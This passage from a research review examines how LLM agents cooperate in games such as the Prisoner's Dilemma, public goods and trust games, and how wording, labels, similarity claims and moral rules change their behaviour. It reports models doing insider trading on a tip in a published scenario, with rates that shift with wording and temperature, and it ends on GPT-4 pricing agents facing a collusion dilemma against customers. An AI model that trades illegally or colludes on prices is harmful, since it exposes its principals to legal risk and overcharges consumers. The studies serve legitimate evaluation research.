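Grok cooperated least when the penalties were 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1, and most when they were 0, 4, 12 and 20. A player who also cared about loyalty to its partner would have more reason to cooperate when the penalties were tiny, so loyalty does not explain Grok's choices. Small decimals may be unusual in training text, but the experiment did not test this.

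The models often moved in opposite directions, so their average rate changed by only 15.4 points across the scales. Each model's range across the scales was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and Grok's reached 85.5 points in English. The faulty Arabic and Chinese goals stayed the same at every scale, so they do not undermine comparisons within a language, but they make it hard to attribute differences between languages to language itself.

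### Insider trading in different words

Models are also sensitive to wording outside games with payoff tables. In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) used a published scenario in which a model trades stocks for a company facing bankruptcy. A colleague gives the model a tip about an unannounced merger and warns that management would be unhappy to discover insider trading. Henselmans and Prinzhorn changed names, punctuation, formatting and wording to make 36 variants, and ran each 300 times in seven models.

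Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B refused to trade on the tip under every variant. The other four models, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen families, changed their behavior with the wording. Llama 3.3's rate of illegal trading varied by 88.7 percentage points across the variants. For example, it traded illegally in 88.3% of runs when its employer was called Phoenix Asset Management and in 43.0% when the employer was called Meridian Partners. Repeated runs of the original prompt varied much less, so chance does not explain these gaps.

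Some of the rewrites changed more than surface details such as a company's name, which has no bearing on whether insider trading is acceptable. In one printed example, the tip about a coming merger became a tip about an acquisition that the company would announce the next day, which adds urgency.

The steady models here came from the two families with the largest layout effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although the versions differed. Perhaps these models learned a clear rule about insider trading in training, but not about whether to cooperate in a game. If so, a model's firm refusal to break the law is little reason to expect it to cooperate steadily.

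*Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, a follow-up from the same organization, the Aithos Foundation, suggests that the original prompt was unusual. It describes 200 variants of different lengths, each run 100 times. Llama 3.3 broke the law in more than 85% of runs with the original text, but in only 1% with much shorter versions. The model may have learned from published copies of the scenario, or the shorter versions may have put less pressure on it. Either way, testing the model with only the published prompt would have been misleading.

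Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, also affects behavior. *Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) reports that DeepSeek and Qwen traded illegally in about 3–5% of runs at temperature 0 and about 30–50% at 0.7, while Mistral's rate fell as the temperature rose. The layout experiment used a temperature of 0.3 and the payoff-scaling experiment used 1.0, which is another reason not to compare their cooperation rates directly.

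### What a robustness audit must vary

In a robustness audit, researchers repeat a test under changes that should not matter and check whether the conclusion still holds. Ye and colleagues recommend writing down the claim, the planned changes and the largest acceptable difference before looking at any results. Statistical significance can't replace that limit. For example, GPT-5.2's 6.2-point memory effect is significant, but it would not undermine a claim that the model usually cooperates.

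How much auditing is needed depends on how people will use the result. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier report of the same experiments, calls for modest checks when a simulation only suggests ideas and the strictest checks when it supports a policy. By the same reasoning, an agent that spends a company's money needs a more thorough audit than one used only in a demonstration.

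The experiments above suggest testing a cooperative agent while varying the system prompt's layout, wording and names, the order of the options, the size of the numbers, the form of the memory, the language and the temperature. The agent should also face scripted opponents that defect, since GPT-5.2's table layout looked harmless when copies of the model played each other. Results for different models should stay separate, because averaging them can hide large changes in opposite directions.

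Audits of small games are cheap. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, 2,000 games cost between $3.68 and $67 depending on the model, and the whole study cost less than $160. A larger audit could combine three persona layouts, three game descriptions, four memory formats, five languages and ten payoff scales, for a total of 1,800 prompts. At the same prices, playing thirty games with each prompt would cost roughly $100 to $1,800 per model.

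Those games were cheap to run partly because each decision needed only about two tokens of output, roughly a word or two. An agent that reasons at length, uses tools and exchanges many messages would cost far more per run. Its operator could test a random sample of the combinations, then repeat runs only for the changes that seem to matter most.

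## What an agent is told about the other player

One sentence about the opponent can change how an agent plays. This may be why the table layout affected GPT-5.2 so much more against programs than against a copy of itself.

Even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a description of the opponent can change the agent's move if it leads the agent to give weight to the opponent's score, or if it suggests that the opponent will make the same choice as the agent. In a repeated game, the description can also change the agent's prediction of how the opponent will respond to its moves.

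### Humans and AIs as opponents

A guessing game shows quite directly that a label can change a model's view of its opponents. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others have worked that out, the best guess is about 22, and if everyone repeats this reasoning endlessly, it is 0. A low guess therefore suggests that a player expects the others to think far ahead.

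Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave this game to 28 models, 50 times for each of three kinds of opponent: humans, "other AI models" and "AI models like you". Twenty-one models guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs, and their average guess was slightly lower against "AI models like you" than against "other AI models". The other seven, mostly older or smaller models, did not show this pattern.

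Kim interprets the difference as self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models may have learned from their training text how people guess in this game, which is well documented, and treated a computer as an opponent that reasons further. The results section also quotes the label as "advanced AI models", although the printed prompts lack the word "advanced". If the prompts did include it, that word alone could have lowered the guesses. This game has no cooperative move, and an opponent that reasons further is not necessarily more cooperative.

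A trust game comes closer to testing cooperation. The model starts with $10 and sends some of it to another player, who receives triple the amount sent and may return a share. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about people who use AI assistants, then tested them in this game. The users mostly wanted to help others in one set of documents and to exploit them in another.

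Both versions then received the same record of ten exchanges in which the other player was generous. The version trained on exploitative users sent $7.3 when the prompt called that player a person, but $3.7 when it called the player an AI-assistant user. The version trained on helpful users sent about $8.6 in both cases. The label therefore had a large effect only in the version that had learned to distrust AI-assistant users.

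But when Kumar and colleagues asked how much money would come back from the AI-assistant user, both versions predicted about $15, even though the distrustful version sent less than half as much as the other. An operator who checks an agent's view of the other player by asking for a prediction could easily miss this difference.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between two others by choosing one of 13 splits. The agents favored their own group when both groups consisted of AI agents, but not when the prompt described the other group as entirely human. The bias could return when agents were unsure whether the others were really human. Because the agents divided points between others, the experiment measures favoritism rather than willingness to give up their own points.

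People may respond less to such labels. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), calling one member of a group an AI instead of a human changed people's contributions by less than 5% of the amount they could give. People saw only the group's total, so they could not easily single out the AI's behavior. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that once people could exchange messages with their partner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated no less with a chatbot than with a human. However, their most common strategy was tit-for-tat with a human and unconditional cooperation with the chatbot, a difference that the cooperation rate alone would not show.

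### Telling a model that it faces itself

Long and Teplica used their twenty-round public goods game to test whether models contribute differently when the opponent is identified as the same model. Some prompts described the opponent as "one other AI agent". Others gave the name of the model reading the prompt, so GPT-4o, for example, was told it would play GPT-4o. This was false in the first two studies, where GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3 235B. The prompts never told a model its own name, so the test worked only if the model could already identify itself by name.

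A collective prompt added "Prioritize collective welfare", a selfish prompt added "Prioritize maximizing your self-payoff", and a neutral prompt gave only the rules. Each pair of models played 100 games for every combination of these prompts, with and without being told the opponent's name. In the first study, the experimenters repeated the rules and who the opponent was at the start of every round, and asked for a reason before each contribution.

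Naming the opponent changed a model's average contribution by up to about 4 points out of 10. Under the collective instruction, GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave roughly 2 to 3 points less when the prompt named them as the opponent, while Sonnet 4 changed by less than half a point. Under the selfish instruction, all three gave 1.2 to 4.2 points more.

Llama 4 seems to be an exception, but the direction of its changes depended on Qwen3's prompt. It gave at least 1.9 points more whenever Qwen3 had the selfish prompt and at least 1.1 points less whenever Qwen3 had the collective one. Qwen3's own contributions moved in the same directions, so Llama 4 was probably matching its partner. The first round supports this explanation, because there were no earlier moves to match and naming the opponent produced gaps of 2 to 3 points in the other three models but not in Llama 4.

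Sonnet 4 sometimes treated the repeated information as pressure. In one game it wrote, "This is the SEVENTH reminder about the game rules". Long and Teplica therefore ran a second study in which they stopped restating the rules and the opponent's identity every round. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword the prompts, and they no longer asked the models for their reasons. Each cell below shows how many more points a model contributed when the prompt said it was playing against itself, first in the original study and then in the second.

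| Instructions | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both players collective** | −2.25 → −0.47 | −0.44 → −0.26 | −1.10 → +0.35 | −2.83 → −0.08 |
| **Both players neutral** | +0.51 → +0.30 | +0.47 → +0.18 | +0.19 → −0.17 | +0.11 → −0.40 |
| **Both players selfish** | +2.98 → +0.15 | +3.25 → +0.53 | +1.96 → −0.47 | +2.64 → −0.63 |
| **GPT-4o and Llama 4 collective, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 selfish** | −2.04 → −0.99 | +3.85 → −0.32 | +2.57 → +0.46 | +4.18 → +0.20 |
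| **GPT-4o and Llama 4 selfish, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 collective** | +1.16 → −0.91 | +0.31 → −1.20 | −1.82 → −0.25 | −2.33 → −0.48 |

The effect shrank more in the second study than Long and Teplica's phrase "slightly less pronounced" suggests. Its average size across all 36 combinations of model and instructions fell from 1.8 points to 0.4. Only two of the 36 differences were larger than 1 point, and 14 had the opposite sign from the first study. For example, a selfish Sonnet 4 playing a collective GPT-4o went from giving 3.85 points more to giving 0.32 points less.

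Three things changed at once, so it is unclear which of them weakened the effect. Reading the opponent's name twenty times may influence a model more than reading it once. Writing out a reason may give a model the chance to notice the name and act on it. The new wording could also have mattered by itself, since small edits changed cooperation substantially in other experiments.

The first study may also have left the selfish instruction out of the prompt that names the opponent. The main text shows that prompt with the instruction, but the full version in the appendix omits it. If the games used the appendix version, models with the "selfish" prompt may have given more when they were named as their own opponent simply because they had not been told to be selfish. The second study's printed prompts include the instruction, and most of the increase disappeared in that study. A missing selfish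 instruction would not explain why GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave less under the collective instruction.

In the third study, four copies of one model actually played together, for 50 games per condition, all with the same instruction. Copies of Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more in a round when told that the others were also Sonnet 4. With the selfish instruction, being told that the others were the same model raised Qwen3's contributions by up to 2.5 points but lowered Llama 4's. GPT-4o showed no statistically significant change under any instruction.

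In the first study, models given the collective prompt mostly contributed less when the other player was labelled with their own name, so Sonnet 4's increase is striking. But the third study didn't only make the label true. It also had four players sharing the pot, so a contributor got back only 0.4 of each point, half as much as with two players. Each player could also see only the group's total. The results still show that truthfully telling a model it is playing copies of itself can change how much it contributes, at least for some models.

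*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that knowing the other player is the same model helps when both do well by making the same choice, as in Stag Hunt, but hurts when they must choose differently. Suppose two copies of a model must each pick one of two jobs, and each job needs one worker. If both reason that the first job is the obvious choice, nobody does the second.

Labels can also divide a larger group. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of nine to twenty-five agents from several open-weight model families on cooperative tasks. When the agents could see each other's model family, they preferred to interact with agents with their own label, although nothing in the task rewarded this. They also used 55% more tokens on average to reach a decision. Neither problem appeared when the experimenters hid the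 labels, and an operator whose agents do not need them can easily do the same.

### Sharing a way of reasoning

A model might cooperate with a copy because it favors its own kind, or because it infers that the copy will decide as it does. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel separated these explanations using more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. They found that cooperation depended on the expected match between choices rather than on shared identity. Models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices matched theirs as with a copy whose choices did.

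A prompt can describe the other player's similarity by degree. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage similar to theirs, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They first tried "you are X% similar to your opponent", but models interpreted it in conflicting ways. The final wording defined similarity as how alike the two agents "reason and come to conclusions" when facing the same problem. It added that each agent was trying to maximize its own points and that both could see the score.

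The models then played a single round of a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that recent models consistently defect in single-round social dilemmas.

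When agents were told how similar the other player was to them, six of the nine models went from always defecting at a score of 0% to always cooperating at 100%. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B, and each reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell to zero as the score rose further. GPT-4o mixed both moves at every score and cooperated only slightly more as similarity increased.

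Each of these rates comes from only ten answers, so Claude's exact peak rate is uncertain. But the contrast between GPT-5.4 mini and the six models that switched completely is far too large to be due to chance.

### Causal and evidential reasoning

The models disagree about whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself, a question philosophers have argued over for decades. Suppose the two play one round after reading the same prompt. According to causal decision theory, the agent should consider only what its choice can cause. It cannot influence the copy's choice, and defecting earns one point more whatever the copy does, so it should defect. According to evidential decision theory, the agent should also consider what its choice indicates about the copy's. The copy will probably choose the same way, so both would probably earn 2 points if the agent cooperates and 1 if it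 defects, and it should therefore cooperate.

At 100% similarity, GPT-5.4 mini reasoned causally, concluding that defecting dominates and that the other agent would reach the same conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent. At 80% similarity, it defected on causal grounds in one reply, but in another it calculated that cooperating would earn 1.6 points on average and defecting 1.4.

That calculation depends on an assumption the prompt leaves open. Let $b$ be the probability that the opponent makes the same choice as the agent. If the opponent otherwise defects, cooperating earns $2b$ and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when $b$ is above one half. If the opponent otherwise makes the opposite choice, cooperating still earns $2b$ but defecting earns $b + 3(1-b)$, so cooperating is better only when $b$ is above three quarters. In most of the replies that Kundu and colleagues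 examined by hand, the models assumed defection, but in a few they assumed the opposite choice. This may be one reason why models switched at different scores.

Kundu and colleagues had another language model classify the reasons in each reply. Maximizing the agent's own points was an important reason in every model and condition, while concern for the players' combined total was mostly absent. As the score rose, more replies argued that similar players would reach the same decision. A high score therefore does not seem to make the models more altruistic. Written reasons do not always reveal what caused a choice, but here the choices fit them well.

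Training can change which kind of reasoning a model uses. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 repeatedly played a copy of itself. Each answer's reward was the average number of points it would earn against other answers from the same batch. A cooperative answer can never beat the batch's average under this rule, so training favored defection.

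Training also changed Kimi's answers outside the game. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy, Kimi never answered yes in 20 attempts before training, but did so 18 times afterwards. A similarity statement that makes one version of a model cooperate may therefore have no effect on the next, even if the new version understands it.

### How much similarity is enough

Kundu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a definition of stable play. Suppose everyone uses the same strategy $s$, and one player considers switching to $s'$. Ordinary game theory assumes that the others stay with $s$. In a *similarity equilibrium*, the player instead assumes that each opponent makes the same switch with probability $b$ and otherwise stays with $s$. For two players, $s$ is stable if no alternative $s'$ earns more:

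$$u(s, s) \ge u\big(s',\ b\,s' + (1-b)\,s\big)$$

Here $u$ is the player's average score, with its own strategy listed first. When $b$ is 0, this is the usual Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. When $b$ is 1, the players always switch together, so the only stable strategies are those that earn the most when everyone uses them.

The similarity needed for cooperation depends on the payoffs. In the game that Ye and colleagues used, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points, mutual cooperation 3 and mutual defection 1. Suppose both players always cooperate, and one considers defecting with probability $e$. Under the definition, the other then defects with probability $be$, and the first player's average score is

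$$3(1-e)(1-be) + 5e(1-be) + be^2$$

Subtracting the 3 points from steady cooperation leaves the gain from the switch:

$$e\,(2 - 3b - be)$$

A complete switch to defection ($e = 1$) gains $2 - 4b$, which is no longer positive once $b$ reaches one half. But for a very small $e$, the last term almost disappears and the gain is about $e(2 - 3b)$, so defecting occasionally remains profitable until $b$ reaches two thirds. Mutual cooperation is stable only when $b$ is at least two thirds, because the definition rules out every profitable switch, including small ones.

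The two thresholds differ because rare defections seldom coincide. A player who occasionally defects gains 2 points when it defects alone and loses 3 when the other defects alone. The loss happens $b$ times as often as the gain, so the two cancel when $3b = 2$, or $b = 2/3$. A player who switches entirely to defection gains 2 points if the other keeps cooperating and loses 2 if the other also switches, so the two cancel when $b = 1/2$.

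The temptation between these thresholds is small. At a similarity of 60%, the best switch is to defect one time in six, which gains less than 0.02 points. A strict application of the theory still predicts some defection there. With these payoffs, always defecting is stable only up to a similarity of one quarter. Between one quarter and two thirds, the stable strategy is to defect with probability

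$$\frac{2 - 3b}{1 + b}$$

At a similarity of one half, for example, each player should defect a third of the time, so predicted cooperation rises gradually in this game. In the game that Kundu and colleagues used, the gain is $e(1 - 2b)$, so the threshold is one half whatever the size of the switch, and the theory predicts a sudden jump in cooperation. Gemini did switch sharply there at its highest reasoning setting, but more gradually when it reasoned less.

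Models also responded to payoff changes roughly as the theory predicts. When Kundu and colleagues increased what a cooperator gives the other player, the threshold fell from 50% to 20% in one version and to 10% in another. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then reached nearly full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%, while GPT-5.4 mini still always defected.

The theory's predictions were less accurate with three players. In a public goods game where its threshold was again one half, only Gemini cooperated at high rates from 60% upwards. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude did not cooperate at all. An agent that cooperates with one similar partner may not do so in a group.

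### When the score means nothing

Some models cooperate even when the statement about similarity contains no useful information. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Perhaps they took the mention of similarity as a sign that the two agents were alike, or that the experimenter wanted cooperation.

Kundu and colleagues also told five of the models which test the score supposedly came from. In some cases, the test compared random die rolls or coin tosses, which have no bearing on how an agent will play. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when these scores were high. GPT-5.4 mini ignored both the random scores and the meaningful ones. Of the other four models, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

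The wording of the score also mattered. "20% different" should mean the same as "80% similar", but Gemma stopped cooperating under the "different" wording unless the difference was 0%. Claude always defected. DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini hardly changed. The word "different" may draw attention to the chance that the other agent will act differently, much as the voting texts in Wang and Zhang's experiment drew attention to different outcomes.

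Real similarity scores are hard to produce. When Kundu and colleagues compared the models' answers to questions about morality and personality, the similarity scores were high enough that the models mostly cooperated. They earned about 1.7 points on average, where mutual cooperation earns 2 and mutual defection earns 1. Scores from a very difficult knowledge test were much lower, and average earnings fell to 1.02. When the models instead judged their similarity on that test by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they rated themselves much more alike and earned 1.62.

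More cooperation does not prove that those judgments were accurate. A model that cooperates at a similarity score of 80% would earn nothing against GPT-5.4 mini, which would defect and collect 3 points. In a real negotiation, the other agent could simply claim to reason the same way. An operator who wants to use similarity should therefore supply the score from a source the other side cannot edit, and base it on how the two agents have behaved in comparable dilemmas.

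## Instructions about goals, character and norms

An operator with no reliable information about the other agent can still tell their own agent what to value or how to reason. The prompt can state an objective, assign a character, set out a moral rule or ask for a particular step of reasoning before each choice. All of these can raise the cooperation rate, but the rate alone doesn't show whether others can exploit the agent. A high rate could come from a conditional cooperator, which cooperates with players who do the same and stops when they take advantage of it, or from a merely compliant agent, which cooperates because the prompt asks for it, whatever the other player does.

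### Objectives

The most direct instruction tells the agent which outcome to care about, as Long and Teplica's collective and selfish prompts did. *The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Horton told versions of GPT-3 to care only about fairness between the players, only about the players' total payoff or only about their own payoff. The newer versions chose accordingly, but the prompts made no difference in older versions.

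Two objectives that both sound cooperative can require opposite responses to a defector. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cares only about the total score should cooperate even with a defector, because the two players then earn 5 points between them instead of 2, although all 5 go to the defector. An agent that cares only about equal scores should cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. Any defector can therefore exploit an agent that follows "prioritize collective welfare" literally, while an agent that follows a fairness instruction literally is a conditional cooperator. The difference may be smaller over many rounds, since punishing a defector can restore cooperation and raise the total later.

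### Characters

When a prompt assigns a character, the model has to infer how that character would act. Phelps and Russell tested five kinds of role on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023, so their results are mainly of historical interest. One competitive role was "a ruthless equities trader who prioritizes personal gain", and one altruistic role was "a selfless philanthropist". The control group got a neutral description or none. The agents played six rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against simple programs. They also played a dictator game, in which they decided how much money to give away.

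| Role | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Share given away in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the competitive role lowered cooperation by 22 points compared with the control group, while the altruistic role raised it by only 11. In the dictator game, altruistic agents gave away 44% of the money even though the instructions gave every player the goal of earning money for itself.

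The averages don't show whether the agents were conditional cooperators. Each agent faced four programs: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and two that played tit-for-tat, one of which opened with a defection. A strict tit-for-tat player would cooperate in two-thirds of its rounds against these four. The altruistic group also averaged two-thirds, but so would an agent that ignored its opponents and cooperated at random two-thirds of the time.

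Agents with a cooperative role cooperated more with partners that cooperated first, but they treated a constant defector much like a tit-for-tat player that defected first. The control group showed a similar pattern, so most of this conditional behavior probably came from the model rather than the role. In the newest of the three versions, altruistic agents cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner, including the constant defector. They followed their role closely, but a selfish opponent could have exploited them in most rounds.

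### What happens when people copy successful strategies

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for complete strategies instead of single moves. The models wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), and GPT-4o turned each strategy into a program. The programs played 1,000-round matches of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. This method lets an operator read and test a strategy before using it.

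Most of the cooperative and neutral strategies resembled tit-for-tat. GPT-4o's cooperative programs cooperated with each other in nearly every round, but with aggressive programs in only 37% of rounds. Here the instruction to be cooperative did produce conditional cooperators, perhaps because the models had learned from the literature on this game. Their strategies drew on game theory even when the prompt avoided technical terms and described a situation such as a trade negotiation.

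Willis and colleagues also had the model criticize and rewrite its strategy. The table below shows the average points per round that GPT-4o's programs earned without this step and then with it.

| | Against an aggressive program | Against a cooperative program |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive program** | 1.81 → 2.20 | 2.09 → 2.57 |
| **Cooperative program** | 1.55 → 2.53 | 3.00 → 2.99 |

Without the rewriting step, two operators choosing between these instructions face a Stag Hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each does best by choosing the same instruction as the other. An aggressive program outscores a cooperative opponent by 2.09 to 1.55, but each program earns 3.00 when both are cooperative. With the rewriting step, the cooperative instruction is the better choice whichever instruction the other operator chooses.

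Willis and colleagues simulated groups of 12 players to see which attitude would spread. After every player had met every other, the simulation copied one player, chosen with probability proportional to its score, and replaced a random player with the copy. These steps repeated until only one attitude remained. The table shows how often that attitude was aggressive in 100 simulations. Each cell gives the result for error-free play, then for play in which 10% of moves were switched at random.

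| | 4 of 12 start aggressive | 8 of 12 start aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 14% → 16% | 66% → 59% |
| **GPT-4o with rewriting** | 19% → 28% | 49% → 63% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 4% → 15% | 36% → 41% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet with rewriting** | 16% → 37% | 50% → 60% |

If attitude made no difference to success, aggression would win about 33% of the time in the first column and 67% in the second. It usually won less often, so copying successful players mostly favored cooperation. But when most players started aggressive, in six of eight cases aggression still won about half of the simulations or more, so a cooperative instruction offers little protection in a market where most agents are already aggressive.

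Rewriting made aggressive strategies more competitive, which Willis and colleagues warn could be dangerous. However, those strategies improved by cooperating more. Two rewritten aggressive programs earned 2.20 points each per round, compared with 1.81 without rewriting, so a takeover by them would also do less damage.

Random errors hurt Claude's cooperative programs too. With 10% of moves switched, they earned 2.07 points per round against each other, down from 2.99, probably because single mistakes set off retaliation.

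### A moral rule for a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a moral rule in GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake collapses for good.

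Five agents can each catch 10 tons a month forever, since the 50 tons left in the lake grow back to 100. If each catches 11 tons instead, 45 tons are left, which grow to 90. The same catch leaves 35 tons in the second month and 15 in the third, so the lake has only 30 tons in the fourth month, less than the 55 needed for each agent to catch 11 again.

Two other versions applied the same mathematics to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. Across all three versions, GPT-4o kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Most of the other models never did. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions from the more successful models' runs, overuse rose by 22%.

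The moral rule uses a kind of reasoning that moral philosophers call universalization, which means asking "What if everybody does that?" The experimenters added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, "the shared resources will decrease next month". Among models that did not already last the full year, the added sentence raised average survival by four months.

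Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing experiment and added several models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. They ran each condition only three to five times, but most of the differences are very large. The table shows how many months the lake survived, out of 12.

| Model | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
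| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |

The rule helped moderately capable models most, because the weakest models could not use it and the strongest could sustain the lake without it.

Moral reasoning may not have caused the improvement, because the added sentence also told the agents the largest sustainable catch. Without that sentence, the GPT-4o mini agents took 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month, while with it they each caught exactly 10 tons every month, as if the limit were a quota. Calculating that limit is hard for weaker models, and even the better ones chose a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time when Piatti and colleagues asked them without a group discussion. An experimenter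 could separate the two explanations by giving some agents only the number and others only the question about everyone doing the same.

For some models, changing the story worked as well as the rule. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where trash builds up and the residents have to remove it, but kept the same mathematical structure. GPT-4o mini and both Llama 3 models then lasted all 12 months without any moral instruction.

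Neither study tested whether a selfish agent can exploit others that follow the rule. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer whose prompt told it to maximize its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare, but the other agents did not have the rule. With GPT-4o, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. In one run, the group persuaded the newcomer to take smaller catches.

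Curvo and colleagues found something similar in mixed groups without the rule. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents could withstand one GPT-4o mini agent that overfished at first, and they persuaded it to cut back. With three GPT-4o mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake collapsed in the first month, before the agents could talk. The moral rule would not solve this problem by itself. It sets a limit but includes no response to agents that exceed it, so an agent that simply obeys it will keep taking 10 tons while another takes 40.

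### Predicting the other player's move

A prompt can also ask for a reasoning step without saying what the agent should value. Akata and colleagues used such a prompt to fix a failure of GPT-4 in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same event, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose different events, both get nothing.

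People often solve this game by taking turns, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favorite event, even against a program that alternated between the two. Against that program, this strategy earns an average of 5 points a round, while taking turns earns 8.5. Yet when Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round.

They therefore asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. With this method, GPT-4 began taking turns from the fifth round. They also tested the method with 195 people, who played ten rounds of each game against GPT-4 with or without the prediction step. In Battle of the Sexes, the step improved coordination and raised people's average score by 0.74 points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it slightly increased mutual cooperation but did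 not change people's scores.

Predicting a move helps most when the best reply is to match it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a correct prediction can also help an agent exploit the other player. When GPT-4 was told in the prompt that its opponent would defect once and cooperate in all other rounds, it defected throughout. When it was told instead that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it resumed cooperating in the third round despite the early defection. The prediction step makes an agent more responsive to others, but the agent's goal determines how it uses the prediction.

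More reasoning in general does not seem to make models more cooperative. Shirado (2025) compared models with and without built-in reasoning in six economic games and found that the reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to enforce norms. Groups with more reasoning models also earned less in repeated play. The models may have differed in other ways, so this comparison can't show how a reasoning instruction would affect a single model.

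### Pricing agents that cooperate against their customers

Instructions can also affect how far selling agents cooperate at their customers' expense. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Leaving out a factor that only changes the currency unit, firm 1 sells this many units when the firms charge $p_1$ and $p_2$:

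$$q_1 = 100\,\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

A lower price attracts customers from the other firm and people who would otherwise buy nothing. The 1 in the denominator represents this second group. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so the firm's profit is $(p_1 - 1)\,q_1$.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) puts the competitive price in this market at about 1.47. When both firms charge that price, neither can gain in a single period by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. By the formula, each firm earns about 22 per period at the competitive price and 34 at the monopoly price. But if only one firm cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.70, it earns about 41 and the other earns 22. The firms therefore face a social dilemma. If they cooperate fully, customers pay almost a third more per unit and buy 73 units instead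 of 94.

The agents could not communicate and were not told that the other firm also used an AI. Both versions of the prompt made long-run profit the top priority and instructed the agent to explore different pricing strategies. One version added that the agent should "not take actions which undermine profitability". The other suggested "possibly risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and stated that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

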